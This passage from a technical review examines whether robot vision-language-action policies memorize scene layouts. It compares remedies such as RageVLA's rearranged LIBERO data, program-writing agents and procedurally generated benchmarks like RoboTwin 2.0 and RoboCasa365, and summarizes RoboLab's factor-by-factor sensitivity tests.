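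*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* describes another remedy, DILL, and tests it in a similar way. DILL trains a policy to predict a summary of the next few images that stays the same when the camera or background changes. Without DILL, the policy never succeeded on swapped views and had a shortcut score of 0.73. With DILL, its success rate was 0.58 and its shortcut score was 0.05.

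Both methods depend on knowing something about the problem beforehand, so neither would reveal an unexpected shortcut in a large collection. Scrubbing requires a task label for every demonstration and was tested on only two tasks at a time. DILL requires its developers to choose which changes the policy should ignore.

### Collecting data that connect

The third object worked because it connected two otherwise separate sets of demonstrations. *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* (Yang, Finn and Sadigh, 2026) studied such connections between robots by comparing varied but unrelated demonstrations with paired ones, in which two robots do the same task in the same scene with similar motions. For changes of camera, variety brought most of the benefit, and pairing added a little more. For changes of gripper, more variety without pairing raised success only from 42% to 44%,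 while paired data did 23 points better on average than unpaired data.

That difference makes sense, because a new camera changes only the picture, while a new gripper changes which motion is correct. On real robots, adding paired demonstrations to Open X-Embodiment data raised success by an average of 22.5% according to the abstract, or 25% according to the main text. Yang and colleagues measured success on a new robot but did not test whether the policy followed a shortcut, so their results support the collection strategy more directly than they support Xing and colleagues' explanation of it.

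The recording routine can also create connections. Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?*, filmed each real-robot demonstration with three cameras and moved one of them afterwards, so consecutive demonstrations shared two camera positions. In simulation, they found a related shortcut in which policies inferred the camera's position from the table and floor. These policies performed worse when the robot's position relative to the table and floor varied. Supplying the true camera position helped all three policies on all six tasks, and raised SmolVLA's success rate at lifting an object from 19.6% to 54.4%. This would be hard to do with Open X-Embodiment because most of its datasets do not include camera positions, as Tian, Wulfe and colleagues (2024) point out in *View-Invariant Policy Learning via Zero-Shot Novel View Synthesis*.

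Training with varied camera positions can make a policy less robust to other changes. In *A Study on Enhancing the Generalization Ability of Visuomotor Policies*, Wang (2025) trained Diffusion Policy on six simulated tasks with many camera positions. Success rose from 25% to 77% when the camera was moved, but fell from 56% to 28% when the lighting changed and from 50% to 17% when the table height changed. This may be because the lighting and height tests used the standard camera position, which made up little or none of the training data.

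Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Eye*, got a better result on a real robot by using a second arm to carry the camera. A policy trained to pick up five kinds of objects from one fixed viewpoint succeeded in 43% of attempts when the camera moved. When half of the training data came from a separate pen task, filmed from many fixed and moving viewpoints, success on the five objects rose to 83%. As with the third object, variety in the data for one task improved performance on others.

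However, varying the camera position did not stop the policy from memorizing where objects stood. Tang and colleagues trained a policy to put pens in a holder, using many camera positions but few holder positions. It succeeded in 95.0% of attempts, but in only 71.9% after they moved the holder by its own width. A version trained on their mixture of fixed and moving viewpoints still succeeded in 90.6% of attempts after the same move. That mixture also varied the holder's position, which is probably the main reason it worked.

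## RageVLA and training on rearranged scenes

Tang and colleagues' best training mixture happened to vary the position of the pen holder. In November 2026, Singh and Kanjilal deliberately varied positions on a much larger scale, moving and turning the objects in LIBERO's demonstrations and training a small policy called RageVLA on the rearranged scenes. They attribute layout memorization to the training data, but they also changed the policy's inputs, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the rearranged data. Singh and Kanjilal both work at the company that developed RageVLA, and all their results come from simulation.

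### Moving a demonstration to a new layout

Singh and Kanjilal's software cuts each of LIBERO's human demonstrations into phases, such as approaching the soup can, grasping it and placing it in the basket. Each phase belongs to the object or fixture it acts on, and the software moves the gripper's path along with that object:

new gripper pose at time t = Tₒ′ · Tₒ⁻¹ · Tₑ(t)

A pose is a position and orientation written as a matrix. Tₑ(t) is the gripper's recorded pose at time t, Tₒ is the object's pose in the recording, and Tₒ′ is its pose in the new scene. The product Tₒ⁻¹ · Tₑ(t) is the gripper's pose relative to the object, for example ten centimeters above it. Multiplying by Tₒ′ puts the gripper ten centimeters above the object's new position. If the object has rotated, the gripper's approach rotates with it.

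The software joins the phases with interpolated movements and plays the new path in the simulator. It keeps only paths that pass the task's success check. This process produced 132,610 training demonstrations, or about 1,000 for each of LIBERO's 130 tasks.

In about 70% of attempts, fixtures can stand anywhere on the table at any angle, and loose objects can stand anywhere the arm can reach. The other attempts use smaller shifts. If the instruction mentions a relation, such as the bowl next to the plate, the software makes only small shifts so that the instruction stays true. Singh and Kanjilal also moved tasks to other rooms and tabletops and trained on 20 paraphrases of each instruction, but they did not change colors or textures.

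### Object positions as a separate input

Most VLAs infer the can's position from the same image features they use for everything else, but RageVLA receives it as a separate input. A small network finds each object in the third-person image and estimates its height. The object's position is the point where the camera's line of sight to it reaches that height. The policy receives each object's type, position, rotation and confidence score. In layouts held out from training, the network finds 99.5% of objects, with a median position error of 2.7 millimeters.

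The policy also receives the robot's state, a compact description of the surfaces and distances in front of the wrist camera, and one summary vector each for the third-person image and the instruction. It has 0.21 billion parameters in total, compared with 3.3 billion for π0.5. A version with an action network almost three times as large scored only 0.01 higher overall.

This accuracy would be harder to get on a real robot. The position network's training labels came from the simulator, and the calculation needs a calibrated camera. The network also recognizes only LIBERO's objects and fixtures.

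### Results on LIBERO-PRO

RageVLA averages 0.55 on LIBERO-PRO's position and task tests, while π0.5, the best of six earlier VLAs on the leaderboard, averages 0.11. RageVLA succeeds in 96% of ordinary LIBERO episodes, although almost none of its training scenes kept the original layout. The results come from one training run.

The baseline of 0.11 may be too low, because the leaderboard's task scores may reflect the instruction fault. The table compares RageVLA with π0.5's position scores from the leaderboard and task scores from the independent rerun, which used the correct instructions.

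| Suite | Position, RageVLA | Position, π0.5 | Task, RageVLA | Task, π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Spatial | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Long | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Object | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.96 | 0.10 |

RageVLA does much better on both tests for Long and Object, but it has no advantage on Goal. The Object tasks all require picking up a grocery item and putting it in the basket, so a policy needs little more than the location of the named item. The training data probably also included many of the altered Object tasks, because the software copies a task into any scene that contains the task's objects. Goal's altered tasks include putting the wine bottle in the bowl, a motion missing from the demonstrations, so locating the bottle accurately is not enough.

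Singh and Kanjilal took no layouts from LIBERO-PRO, but their random placement can produce the benchmark's swapped layouts. The position test is therefore within the range of layouts RageVLA was trained on, but far outside the range for π0.5. RageVLA remains weak on features that did not vary in its training data. When objects in the Long suite change appearance, it succeeds in only 45% of episodes, compared with 92% for π0.5 on the leaderboard.

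Other VLAs have also done better than 0.11. In *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) trained a policy to produce an internal plan, in numbers instead of words, before it acts. It scored 0.39 on position and 0.37 on task over the four suites. In *CaPtain*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) compare several policies, including a version of π0.5 trained further by reinforcement learning (trial and error), which averages 0.50. This version comes close to RageVLA without an object list, although it may have been trained on LIBERO-PRO scenes. The comparison does not distinguish such training from ordinary LIBERO training.

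### Shuffling the positions

A policy could score well on rearranged scenes without locating the objects if it had trained on enough layouts to store a path that happens to suit each test layout. Singh and Kanjilal therefore changed RageVLA's inputs during the test. In the most informative version, they gave each object on the list the position of the next one, while the scene and the camera images stayed the same. The table shows success over 200 episodes of the Object suite in each condition.

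| Change to the input | Original layouts | Swapped layouts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.965 | 0.965 |
| Object list removed | 0.965 | 0.69 |
| Wrist description removed | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Positions shuffled | 0.215 | 0.03 |

In the original layouts, a stored path would still lead to the right object after the listed positions were shuffled. But RageVLA's successes fell from 193 to 43. The false positions must have caused the drop, because nothing else had changed. The loss of the correct positions cannot explain it, since removing the whole list did not reduce successes in those layouts. This is stronger evidence than a benchmark score because it identifies an input that affects what the policy does, while many different strategies could produce the same score.

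Singh and Kanjilal conclude that the policy's actions are "computed from the object list, not recalled". The rest of the table does not fully support this. Without the list, RageVLA still succeeded in 96.5% of episodes in the original layouts, so it has another way to reach the target. In the swapped layouts it succeeded in only 69%, though it does equally well in both kinds of layout when it has the list. It may therefore still depend on objects being near their usual places, perhaps because they were moved only a little in some of the training scenes.

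They also report only success rates for this test, not where the gripper went. If the gripper closed at the false position, the policy was following the list. If it stopped partway, the conflict between the list and the images may have confused the policy.

The displacement test shows that RageVLA can reach objects far from their original places. When the target moved 28 centimeters along x, RageVLA succeeded in 86.5% of episodes, compared with 10.5% for π0.5. When the target moved the same distance along y, RageVLA's success rate fell to 49.5%.

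### Whether rearranged data are enough

Singh and Kanjilal did not train π0.5 on the rearranged demonstrations or RageVLA's action network on the original ones. Those two runs would help separate the effect of the data from the effect of the inputs.

The closest substitute for the first run is an experiment in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026), which trained SmolVLA to grasp whichever of five objects the instruction named. SmolVLA succeeded in 90% of episodes when each object stayed within its own region of 4 by 6 centimeters, but in only 2% when objects could be anywhere in an area of 35 by 50 centimeters in both training and testing. Increasing the demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 made no meaningful difference. π0.5 reached 6% with fully random placement and improved only slightly with more data.

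With fully random placement, SmolVLA grasped any object in only 12% of episodes and ended within five centimeters of the requested one in 4%, so choosing the wrong object was not the main cause of these failures. The varied data had removed the benefit of memorizing positions, but the policy had not learned to find objects instead.

Emukpere and colleagues also tested a middle case, in which each object appeared in three of five small regions during training. SmolVLA always reached the requested object in those regions, so it must have used its cameras to tell which of the three held the object. When the object was in one of the other two regions, the arm reached it in only 2% of episodes and never grasped it. The policy had learned to associate each object with its three training regions, even though other objects had appeared in the remaining two.

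These results make it doubtful that rearranged data alone explain RageVLA's success. They are inconclusive because the simulator, tasks and source of the demonstrations all differed, and because the reinforcement-trained π0.5 suggests that a VLA without an object list can do much better. When data are narrow, a policy can easily fit the demonstrations by memorizing them. Whether it learns something better from wider data also depends on the model. Gerigk and colleagues found a similar dependence on the model among VLAs trained on the same camera shortcut.

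### Agents that write programs

Another approach uses a language model to write a program instead of learning motions from demonstrations. The program calls existing tools, for example to outline the soup can in an image, measure its distance with a depth camera and plan a path for the arm. The can's position is a variable that the program can measure in each scene.

*CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CaP-Agent0, an agent of this kind that writes new code for every episode without any training on the tasks. *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead has a language model write one program per task, test it in 15 practice layouts, find out why it fails and repair it. The finished program runs in 50 other layouts. *CaAP* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets the program stop partway when something looks wrong so the language model can write the next step. Fan and colleagues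 trained a small open model, CaPtain-4B, to write such code by practicing on LIBERO's original tasks, mostly in widely varied layouts.

The table gives average success on the position and task tests of Object, Goal and Spatial. RageVLA's average on the same tests is 58%.

| System | Practice on each test task | Success | Language-model cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaP-Agent0 | None | 18.0% | Not reported |
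| CaAP | None | 53.9% | Not reported |
| CaAP | 34 episodes | 73.1% | $2.30 |
| CaPtain-4B | None | 78.5% | None; runs locally |
| ASPIRE with Claude Opus 4.6 | 204 episodes | 61.7% | $22.90 |
| ASPIRE with Claude Opus 5.5 | 176 episodes | 98.9% | $10.80 |

Nearly all the altered tasks are therefore solvable, so flaws in the benchmark do not explain π0.5's failures on them. ASPIRE's result depends heavily on the language model it uses. On Goal's position test, success ranged from 15% with GPT-6 Luna to 99% with Claude Opus 5.5. With Opus 5.5, writing and repairing a program took an average of 46 minutes per task across the three suites. RageVLA needs no such preparation and computes its next actions in milliseconds, but it cannot pursue goals it was not trained on.

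Knowing where the objects are is not enough for these agents either. In *VLCP*, Naouali, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the objects' exact positions from the simulator and tested it once on each of 57 ordinary LIBERO tasks. The model completed 2 tasks when it wrote the control code only at the start, and 20 when it could look at new images and rewrite the code about ten times per episode.

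The agents' scores are not directly comparable with those of VLAs. π0.5 does not encounter the altered scenes until the test, while ASPIRE practices on the same altered tasks and gets feedback on whether each attempt succeeded. Without ASPIRE's debugging system and program search, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in only 14% of episodes. Unlike RageVLA, the agents also use depth cameras. Huang and colleagues allow up to 8,000 simulation steps per episode, while LIBERO usually allows at most 520. Some of the tools supplied to the agents also make particular tasks easier. *RAPID* (2026), which describes another program-writing agent, attributes ASPIRE's lead on Goal's position test to a ready-made motion routine that helps with drawers.

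Programs can memorize layouts too. LIBERO-PRO's swap test always exchanges the same pairs of objects, so the practice and test layouts for a task probably differ by only a few centimeters. A program that stored coordinates from practice might pass without measuring anything. But people can read a program to check for this, unlike a neural network. Huang and colleagues also require the reusable tools their agent saves to measure positions or take them as inputs. On a real two-armed robot, one of their finished programs still poured oil and added seasoning after the researchers moved the containers, but they do not report a success rate.

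## RoboCasa, RoboTwin 2.0 and procedurally generated scenes

Singh and Kanjilal rearranged scenes that people had built for LIBERO. In procedural scene generation, software builds each scene by sampling the room, its furniture and its objects from rules. Each random seed, the number that starts the sampling, gives a different scene. The method first became common in games and navigation. OpenAI's Procgen (2019) generates levels for 16 video games, so an agent can be tested on levels it didn't train on. In some of the games, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels before their test scores caught up with their training scores. ProcTHOR (2022) generated 10,000 houses for simulated robots to move around in. Imitation learning for robot arms also needs a demonstration for every training scene.

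### From a floor plan to a demonstration

RoboCasa builds whole kitchens and RoboTwin 2.0 builds tabletops, but the steps are similar.

1. The software chooses a room plan. RoboCasa has ten, from a single wall of cabinets to a U-shape with an island. RoboTwin 2.0 skips this step.
2. It chooses fixtures and surfaces. A RoboCasa "style" determines the appliances, cabinet panels and handles, and the software can add any of 100 AI-generated textures to each of the walls, floor, counters and cabinets. RoboTwin 2.0 has 11,000 textures for tables and backgrounds.
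3. It chooses the objects for the task and, in RoboTwin 2.0, some irrelevant ones as clutter.
4. It places them. In RoboTwin 2.0, stored notes indicate where each object can sensibly stand, and the software avoids positions where objects would collide. It also excludes clutter that resembles the target. To keep objects within reach, it tries grasps from several directions and has a motion planner look for a workable path.
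5. It varies the conditions. RoboTwin 2.0 changes the lighting, the wording of the instruction and the table height, the last by up to three centimeters. Camera position is not among its standard variations.
6. It produces a demonstration. RoboCasa uses MimicGen, which adapts human recordings to new object positions in much the same way as Singh and Kanjilal's software. RoboTwin 2.0 uses programs that a language model writes and then repairs after watching trial runs.

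Discarding failed attempts can narrow the range of scenes. MimicGen keeps only successful ones, so layouts that it handles badly are rare in the training data. RoboTwin 2.0 reports that its automated demonstrator succeeded in 78.8% of attempts with the benchmark's standard robot but only 25.1% with the less agile Piper arm.

*RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026), the successor to RoboCasa, has many more kitchens. It combines 50 floor plans, modeled on American homes listed for sale, with 50 styles each to make 2,500 training kitchens. The ten test kitchens use the original RoboCasa floor plans and share no fixtures, appliances or room textures with the training kitchens. *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026) describes splitting RoboTwin 2.0's textures and instruction templates into separate training and test sets.

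| Benchmark | What varies | What the test holds back |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa | Floor plan, style, textures, objects | Individual objects; styles in two of five test kitchens |
| RoboCasa365 | Floor plan, style, objects | Floor plans, fixtures, appliances, room textures |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | Clutter, textures, lighting, table height, wording | Textures and instruction templates |

### New combinations of familiar parts

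A large number of scenes can overstate their variety. RoboCasa's 120 kitchens come from only ten floor plans, and people recorded 50 demonstrations of each basic task in randomly chosen kitchens. If all kitchens are equally likely, the chance that a task's demonstrations miss a particular kitchen is (119/120)⁵⁰, or 66%, while the chance that they miss a particular floor plan is (9/10)⁵⁰, or 0.5%. A randomly drawn test kitchen would therefore usually be new for that task, but its floor plan would almost always have appeared in the demonstrations.

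This limits what a test on new random seeds can detect. A policy that had memorized 50 exact scenes would fail, but a policy could still pass through layout memorization, by recognizing which of the ten floor plans it was in and recalling where the sink was.

Testing on floor plans held back from training would expose a policy that had memorized its training layouts, and testing on held-back objects would expose one that could grasp only the particular mugs in its training data. Nasiriany and colleagues used unseen objects for RoboCasa's original test in 2024, but they do not mention holding back floor plans. A test with new rooms and objects still uses the generator's placement rules. If the software always put the mug to the left of the coffee machine, a policy could learn to reach left of the machine in any kitchen without looking for the mug.

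Testing a policy in scenes from a different generator would also change the placement rules, cameras, simulated physics and look of the images. Success would be stronger evidence that the policy had learned the task, but failure would be harder to interpret because unfamiliar images alone could cause it. Such tests are rare in robot manipulation. *XPolicyLab* (2026), which describes shared software for evaluating policies, lists π0.5 at 70.7% in RoboTwin 2.0's clean scenes and 6.9% on another simulated benchmark, RoboDojo. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the generator, because RoboDojo also has different tasks, some of which require memory or many steps.

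RoboCasa365 uses one name for two of these kinds of test. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 succeeded in 15.1% of episodes in the ten test kitchens after training only in the 2,500 kitchens. It succeeded in 51.1% after further training on 500 demonstrations per task from those ten kitchens, so only the first figure measures success in unfamiliar rooms.

### RoboTwin 2.0 with and without randomized training

RoboTwin 2.0 reports separate scores for clean and randomized scenes, but papers use two training protocols. *PerturBot* (2026) calls them "Clean2Random", which trains only on clean scenes, and "Full", which trains on both. The official leaderboard of Chen and colleagues requires clean-only training, with 50 demonstrations per task. Full training, as described in *Riemann-1.0* (2026), adds 500 randomized demonstrations per task.

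The table shows success rates in percent for four policies that have results under both protocols. The clean-only scores come from an August 10, 2026 leaderboard snapshot in *XPolicyLab*. The full-training scores come from *Riemann-1.0*, except X-VLA's, which Jiang and colleagues list.

| Policy | Clean-only training: clean test | Clean-only training: randomized test | Full training: clean test | Full training: randomized test |
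|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | 77.8 | 1.9 | 91.9 | 91.8 |
| π0.5 | 70.7 | 46.0 | 82.7 | 76.8 |
| X-VLA | 68.0 | 20.9 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| ABot-M0 | 57.4 | 22.9 | 86.1 | 85.1 |

Fast-WAM leads the clean-only leaderboard, which ranks policies by clean score, but has the lowest randomized score in the top ten. ABot-M0 ranks tenth by clean score but third among those ten by randomized score. Averaging the two scores would hide this difference, since Fast-WAM averages 39.9% and ABot-M0 averages 40.2%. *DiffWAM* (2026) reproduces Fast-WAM's collapse with its own clean-only version, which scores 70.2% clean and 1.5% randomized.

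With full training, Fast-WAM's gap shrinks from 76 points to 0.1. Full training uses eleven times as many demonstrations, which may explain part of the rise in its clean score. But the gap nearly disappears mainly because the randomized test measures something different after full training. Apart from the reserved textures and wordings, the test scenes are then mostly new samples from a generator whose scenes the policy has already trained on.

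*ΔWAM* reports 92.8% on clean scenes and 92.1% on randomized ones, and interprets the small gap as "little reliance on training-scene appearance". The scores it uses for comparison match full-training results, so ΔWAM presumably had full training too. In that case, the small gap shows that the model can handle the kinds of variation it was trained on, which is useful, but not that it could handle them without that training. Nine of the ten policies in *Riemann-1.0* have gaps below two points, and even the audit's small probe has a gap of one point. A small gap doesn't require pretraining either, since *Motubrain* (2026) reports 91.5% and 91.3% for a version without it.

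A small gap is also weak evidence against layout memorization, because none of the five randomized factors rearranges the task's own objects. A different table height raises or lowers them slightly, and clutter may force the arm to take another path, but a policy that relied on the objects' usual positions could still do about equally well in both tests. A large gap after clean-only training does not prove memorization either, since the policy may have done worse because the camera images were too unfamiliar.

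Results in *Foresight Forcing* (2026) suggest that unfamiliar images are a large part of the problem. One of its baselines, a pretrained policy, trained on only clean RoboTwin 2.0 demonstrations, then made 20 more passes through them with altered image appearance. It reached 84.2% on clean scenes and 67.8% on randomized ones without training on any randomized scenes from the simulator. The paper's own method reached 82.3% and 60.0% after the same amount of extra training without the altered images.

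Chen and colleagues tested more directly whether what a policy learns from randomized scenes carries over to other tasks. They trained π0 and RDT, another policy for two-armed robots, on 9,600 demonstrations of 32 tasks, using either all clean or all randomized scenes. They then trained each policy on clean demonstrations of new tasks and tested it in randomized scenes. RDT succeeded in 14.6% of episodes when first trained on clean scenes and 24.8% when first trained on randomized ones. For π0, the figures were 24.9% and 29.1%.

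Since the number of demonstrations was the same, the extra variety probably caused the improvement. But it did not help on every task. π0's success rate at moving a can next to a pot was 35% after clean training and 22% after randomized training. The test scenes also came from the same generator as the training scenes, so the result shows transfer to new tasks but leaves transfer to a new generator untested.

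### How many kitchens are enough

In RoboCasa365, Nasiriany and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how the number of training scenes affects robot manipulation. They used MimicGen to create demonstrations of 17 basic tasks in 5, 25 or 2,500 kitchens and trained GR00T N1.5 on each set. They tested each model in the ten held-out kitchens, before and after further training on 50 demonstrations per task from those kitchens.

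| Training kitchens | Floor plans × styles | Success in new kitchens | Success after training in the test kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 × 1 | 29.6% | 53.3% |
| 25 | 5 × 5 | 39.6% | 56.7% |
| 2,500 | 50 × 50 | 44.7% | 62.4% |

The first fivefold increase added ten percentage points in new kitchens, while the next hundredfold increase added only five. The first step added styles but no floor plans, so varied appliances and surfaces account for much of the total gain. The second step added both, so its effect could come from either. With 30 attempts at each of 17 tasks, chance could plausibly produce a five-point difference, so the second step's true effect might be smaller or larger than measured. The total gain of 15 points is much too large to be due to chance.

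This experiment shows that test performance improves with more kitchens. It does not show how many are needed for test performance to match training performance, because Nasiriany and colleagues do not report how the three versions performed in their own training kitchens. The closest comparison uses two other versions of GR00T N1.5. One succeeded at 43.0% of basic tasks in the 2,500 training kitchens, and the other at 41.9% in the ten new ones. These similar rates suggest that the gap for simple tasks is small by 2,500 kitchens. But the first version trained only on human demonstrations, while the second trained on both human and generated ones, and for fewer steps.

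Most of the "training" kitchens in this comparison were also new to the policy for any given task. Each task had 100 human demonstrations, which could cover at most 100 of the 2,500 kitchens, or 4%. The 43.0% is therefore closer to a score for new combinations of familiar parts than for memorized scenes. The comparison supports the view that unfamiliar floor plans and fixtures add little difficulty to basic tasks once a policy has trained on many different ones.

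For tasks with several steps, the same two versions scored 9.6% in the training kitchens and 0.0% in the new ones. The mix of training data is a more likely cause of this difference than a failure to generalize. Generated demonstrations covered only basic tasks and supplied four times as many hours as the human ones. When Nasiriany and colleagues trained another version on all the data at once, including demonstrations from the test kitchens, it still completed only 9.0% of these tasks, a low score that unfamiliar rooms cannot explain.

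Adding more demonstrations from the same kitchens did not help either. Nasiriany and colleagues trained one model on human demonstrations from the 2,500 kitchens and another on both human and generated demonstrations from those kitchens. After further training on 50 demonstrations per task from the test kitchens, the first model averaged 40.0% and the second 35.9%. They attribute the difference to the uneven quality of the generated motions. Whatever the cause, neither the number of demonstrations nor the number of kitchens reliably measures how much useful variety a dataset contains.

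### Learning the generator's rules

A scene generator builds every scene from the same library of parts and the same set of rules, and a policy can fit those rules instead of learning the task. For example, RoboTwin 2.0 never adds clutter that resembles the target. This keeps the instructions unambiguous, but it also lets a policy identify the target by its rough color or shape. Testing on new seeds would not expose this weakness, because the same rule applies to every scene.

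The demonstration programs can also create such regularities. One example is the tendency to start with the red block, which Li, Li and colleagues found in five policies. Randomizing the table's texture 11,000 times would not remove that shortcut.

RoboCasa365 provides evidence about features that varied little in training. Nasiriany and colleagues fully trained GR00T N1.5, including on demonstrations from the test kitchens, then changed one feature at a time. The table shows the model's success on multi-step tasks, grouped by whether the task had occurred in the 2,500 kitchens.

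| Change at test | Tasks from the 2,500 kitchens | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 42.1% |
| New wording | 38.3% | 39.2% |
| Cameras shifted | 28.8% | 31.5% |
| Arm's starting angles changed | 27.9% | 32.1% |
| Robot's base moved or turned | 31.2% | 30.2% |

Rewording the instructions had little effect, but each of the other changes reduced the number of successes by 23% to 31%. Training on thousands of kitchens did not make the policy robust to a different starting position within a kitchen. Nasiriany and colleagues did not record where the arm went, so the losses could come from memorization or weak generalization. They also did not report the sizes of the changes, so the scores are hard to compare with those on LIBERO-Plus.

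The best reply to the objection is that generated scenes also improve performance on real robots, where the generator's rules do not apply. Chen and colleagues tested RDT on four tasks with a real two-armed robot after training it on 10 real demonstrations, 1,000 generated ones, or both. The real demonstrations were all recorded on uncluttered tables.

| Real test scene | 10 real | 1,000 generated | Both |
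|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar background, no clutter | 29.5% | Not tested | 43.0% |
| Familiar background, clutter | 14.0% | Not tested | 41.5% |
| New background, no clutter | 15.5% | 36.5% | 39.0% |
| New background, clutter | 9.0% | 29.5% | 42.0% |

The policy succeeded in 29.5% of attempts on a cluttered real table, so it had learned more than quirks of the simulator. Adding the generated data helped most in cluttered scenes, which the real demonstrations did not cover. The 367% improvement claimed in the abstract comes from the last row alone, where success rose from 9% to 42%. The average gain over all four rows was 24 percentage points.

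The experiment does not show how much of this gain came from variety, because Chen and colleagues did not try 1,000 generated demonstrations in clean scenes. They also shifted the simulated cameras by up to a centimeter for this test, which the standard generator does not do. That may have helped the policy tolerate small errors in camera position on the real robot.

Kitchen experiments support the same conclusion. In 2024, Nasiriany and colleagues found that adding RoboCasa's generated demonstrations to real ones raised success in a real kitchen from 13.6% to 24.4% with familiar objects, and from 2.6% to 9.3% with objects absent from the real demonstrations. With RoboCasa365's data and a newer policy, success on four real tasks rose from 61.8% to 79.8%. In both cases, the robot had real demonstrations from a kitchen like the test kitchen, so these results provide little evidence about performance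 in an unfamiliar home.

These gains show that policies learn more than the generator's rules, but they do not make a score from inside the generator a good estimate of success outside it. One way to test this without a real robot is to change something that the generator normally keeps fixed. RoboTwin 2.0-Plus applies LIBERO-Plus's seven kinds of change, including new camera positions and robot starts, to RoboTwin's tasks. *ΔWAM* reports tests on this benchmark and concludes that a large change in viewing geometry takes the policy beyond the range that its training method covers, even though the policy's scores on clean and randomized scenes differ by only 0.7 points.

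## RoboLab and factor-by-factor tests of policies trained on real-robot data

Most of the policies discussed so far finished their training in the simulator used to test them. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) takes policies trained on real-robot data and tests them in simulated scenes that none of them had seen. These policies can't have memorized where the banana is in a RoboLab scene, but they may still depend on conditions that rarely changed in their real data, such as the camera position or the arm's starting pose.

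All five policies finished their training on DROID, a large and varied real-robot dataset recorded with one standard set-up of a Franka arm, a third-person camera and a wrist camera. The policies are π0, π0-FAST, π0.5, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 and a policy built on the vision-language model PaliGemma.

The main benchmark, RoboLab-120, has 120 pick-and-place tasks, and each policy ran ten episodes of each task. π0.5 succeeded in 28.0% of episodes, π0-FAST in 15.5%, and the other three policies in 3% to 7%. These are no longer leading policies, since four of the five now rank 18th to 21st on NVIDIA's leaderboard. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) explains that all episodes of a task start from the same scene. This is nearly true of LIBERO as well, but it matters less in RoboLab-120 because the policies never trained on RoboLab-120's scenes.

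### Changing one thing at a time

Yang and colleagues ran the sensitivity tests on two easy tasks: putting a banana in a bowl, and putting a banana and a cube in a bowl. They tried ten backgrounds, four table textures and several kinds of lighting, with intensity varying 500-fold. They also moved the objects at random within 10, 20 or 30 centimeters of their usual places, and moved and turned each camera. The table shows success rates in percent.

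| Change | π0.5 | π0-FAST | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light color | 96.7 | 93.3 | 6.7 |
| Shadows | 100.0 | 90.0 | 0.0 |
| Dim light | 90.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Overexposure | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Background | 85.0 | 70.0 | 25.0 |
| Table texture | 87.5 | 60.0 | 22.5 |
| Objects within 10 cm | 95.0 | 55.0 | 22.5 |
| Objects within 20 cm | 95.0 | 40.0 | 20.0 |
| Objects within 30 cm | 62.5 | 35.0 | 17.5 |
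| Third-person camera | 85.0 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| Wrist camera | 60.0 | 25.0 | 10.0 |

Only π0.5 succeeded in 90 to 100% of episodes under lighting changes, although Yang and colleagues report that range for the models in general. π0 never succeeded with shadows or overexposure, but its 70% success rate in dim light shows that it can do the tasks. Yang and colleagues also write that new textures lowered success by less than 5%, but the table has no unperturbed row, so readers cannot use it to check that figure or to see how much any other change lowered success.

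π0.5 copes well with moved objects. When LIBERO-PRO shifted the target by 14 centimeters, the version of π0.5 trained on LIBERO succeeded in only about 60% of episodes. The DROID version still succeeds in 95% with shifts of up to 20 centimeters. The tasks differ and many of the random shifts are smaller than the limit, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that LIBERO's narrow demonstrations caused much of the earlier weakness.

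### Inferring which conditions go with success

Success rates alone don't show how far a camera can move before a policy fails. Yang and colleagues estimate this in four steps:

1. They run many episodes with random displacements and record each displacement and whether the policy succeeded.
2. They train a small neural network to predict the distribution of displacements from the outcome.
3. They correct for displacements that came up more often than others.
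4. They draw 5,000 samples from the distribution for successful episodes and look at where they concentrate.

The reasoning is Bayes' rule. If every displacement d is equally likely beforehand, then

p(d | success) ∝ P(success | d)

so the resulting curve has the same shape as the success rate plotted against displacement. A peak near zero means that the policy needs the camera close to its usual pose, and a flat curve means that it tolerates movement.

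The curve does not show how often the policy succeeds overall. If a policy succeeds 90% of the time when the camera moves less than five centimeters and 10% of the time when it moves five to ten, then 90% of its successes come from the smaller displacements. A policy with success rates of 9% and 1% would have the same curve, so readers also need the success rates.

Every policy's successes cluster tightly around the wrist camera's usual pose but spread over a wider range of third-person camera poses. Success rates are also lower when the wrist camera moves. If each camera entry in the table covers 20 episodes, as the design suggests, the three policies together succeeded in 36 of 60 episodes with the third-person camera moved and 19 of 60 with the wrist camera moved. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, though the gap for π0.5 alone (17 successes against 12) plausibly could be.

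The comparison also depends on how Yang and colleagues measure displacement. They add the distance in meters to the rotation in radians, so moving a camera ten centimeters counts the same as turning it about six degrees. But a ten-centimeter move changes the wrist camera's picture far more than it changes the picture from a camera across the table, because the wrist camera is closer to the objects.

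*MolmoSpaces* (2026), which used a different simulator, found that blocking the wrist camera reduced the success of a DROID-trained π0.5 to 2%, while blocking the third-person camera reduced it to 20%. A policy that relies this heavily on the wrist image should do worse when that camera moves relative to the gripper, which would be the same weak generalization that Tsagkas and colleagues demonstrated with a third-person camera.

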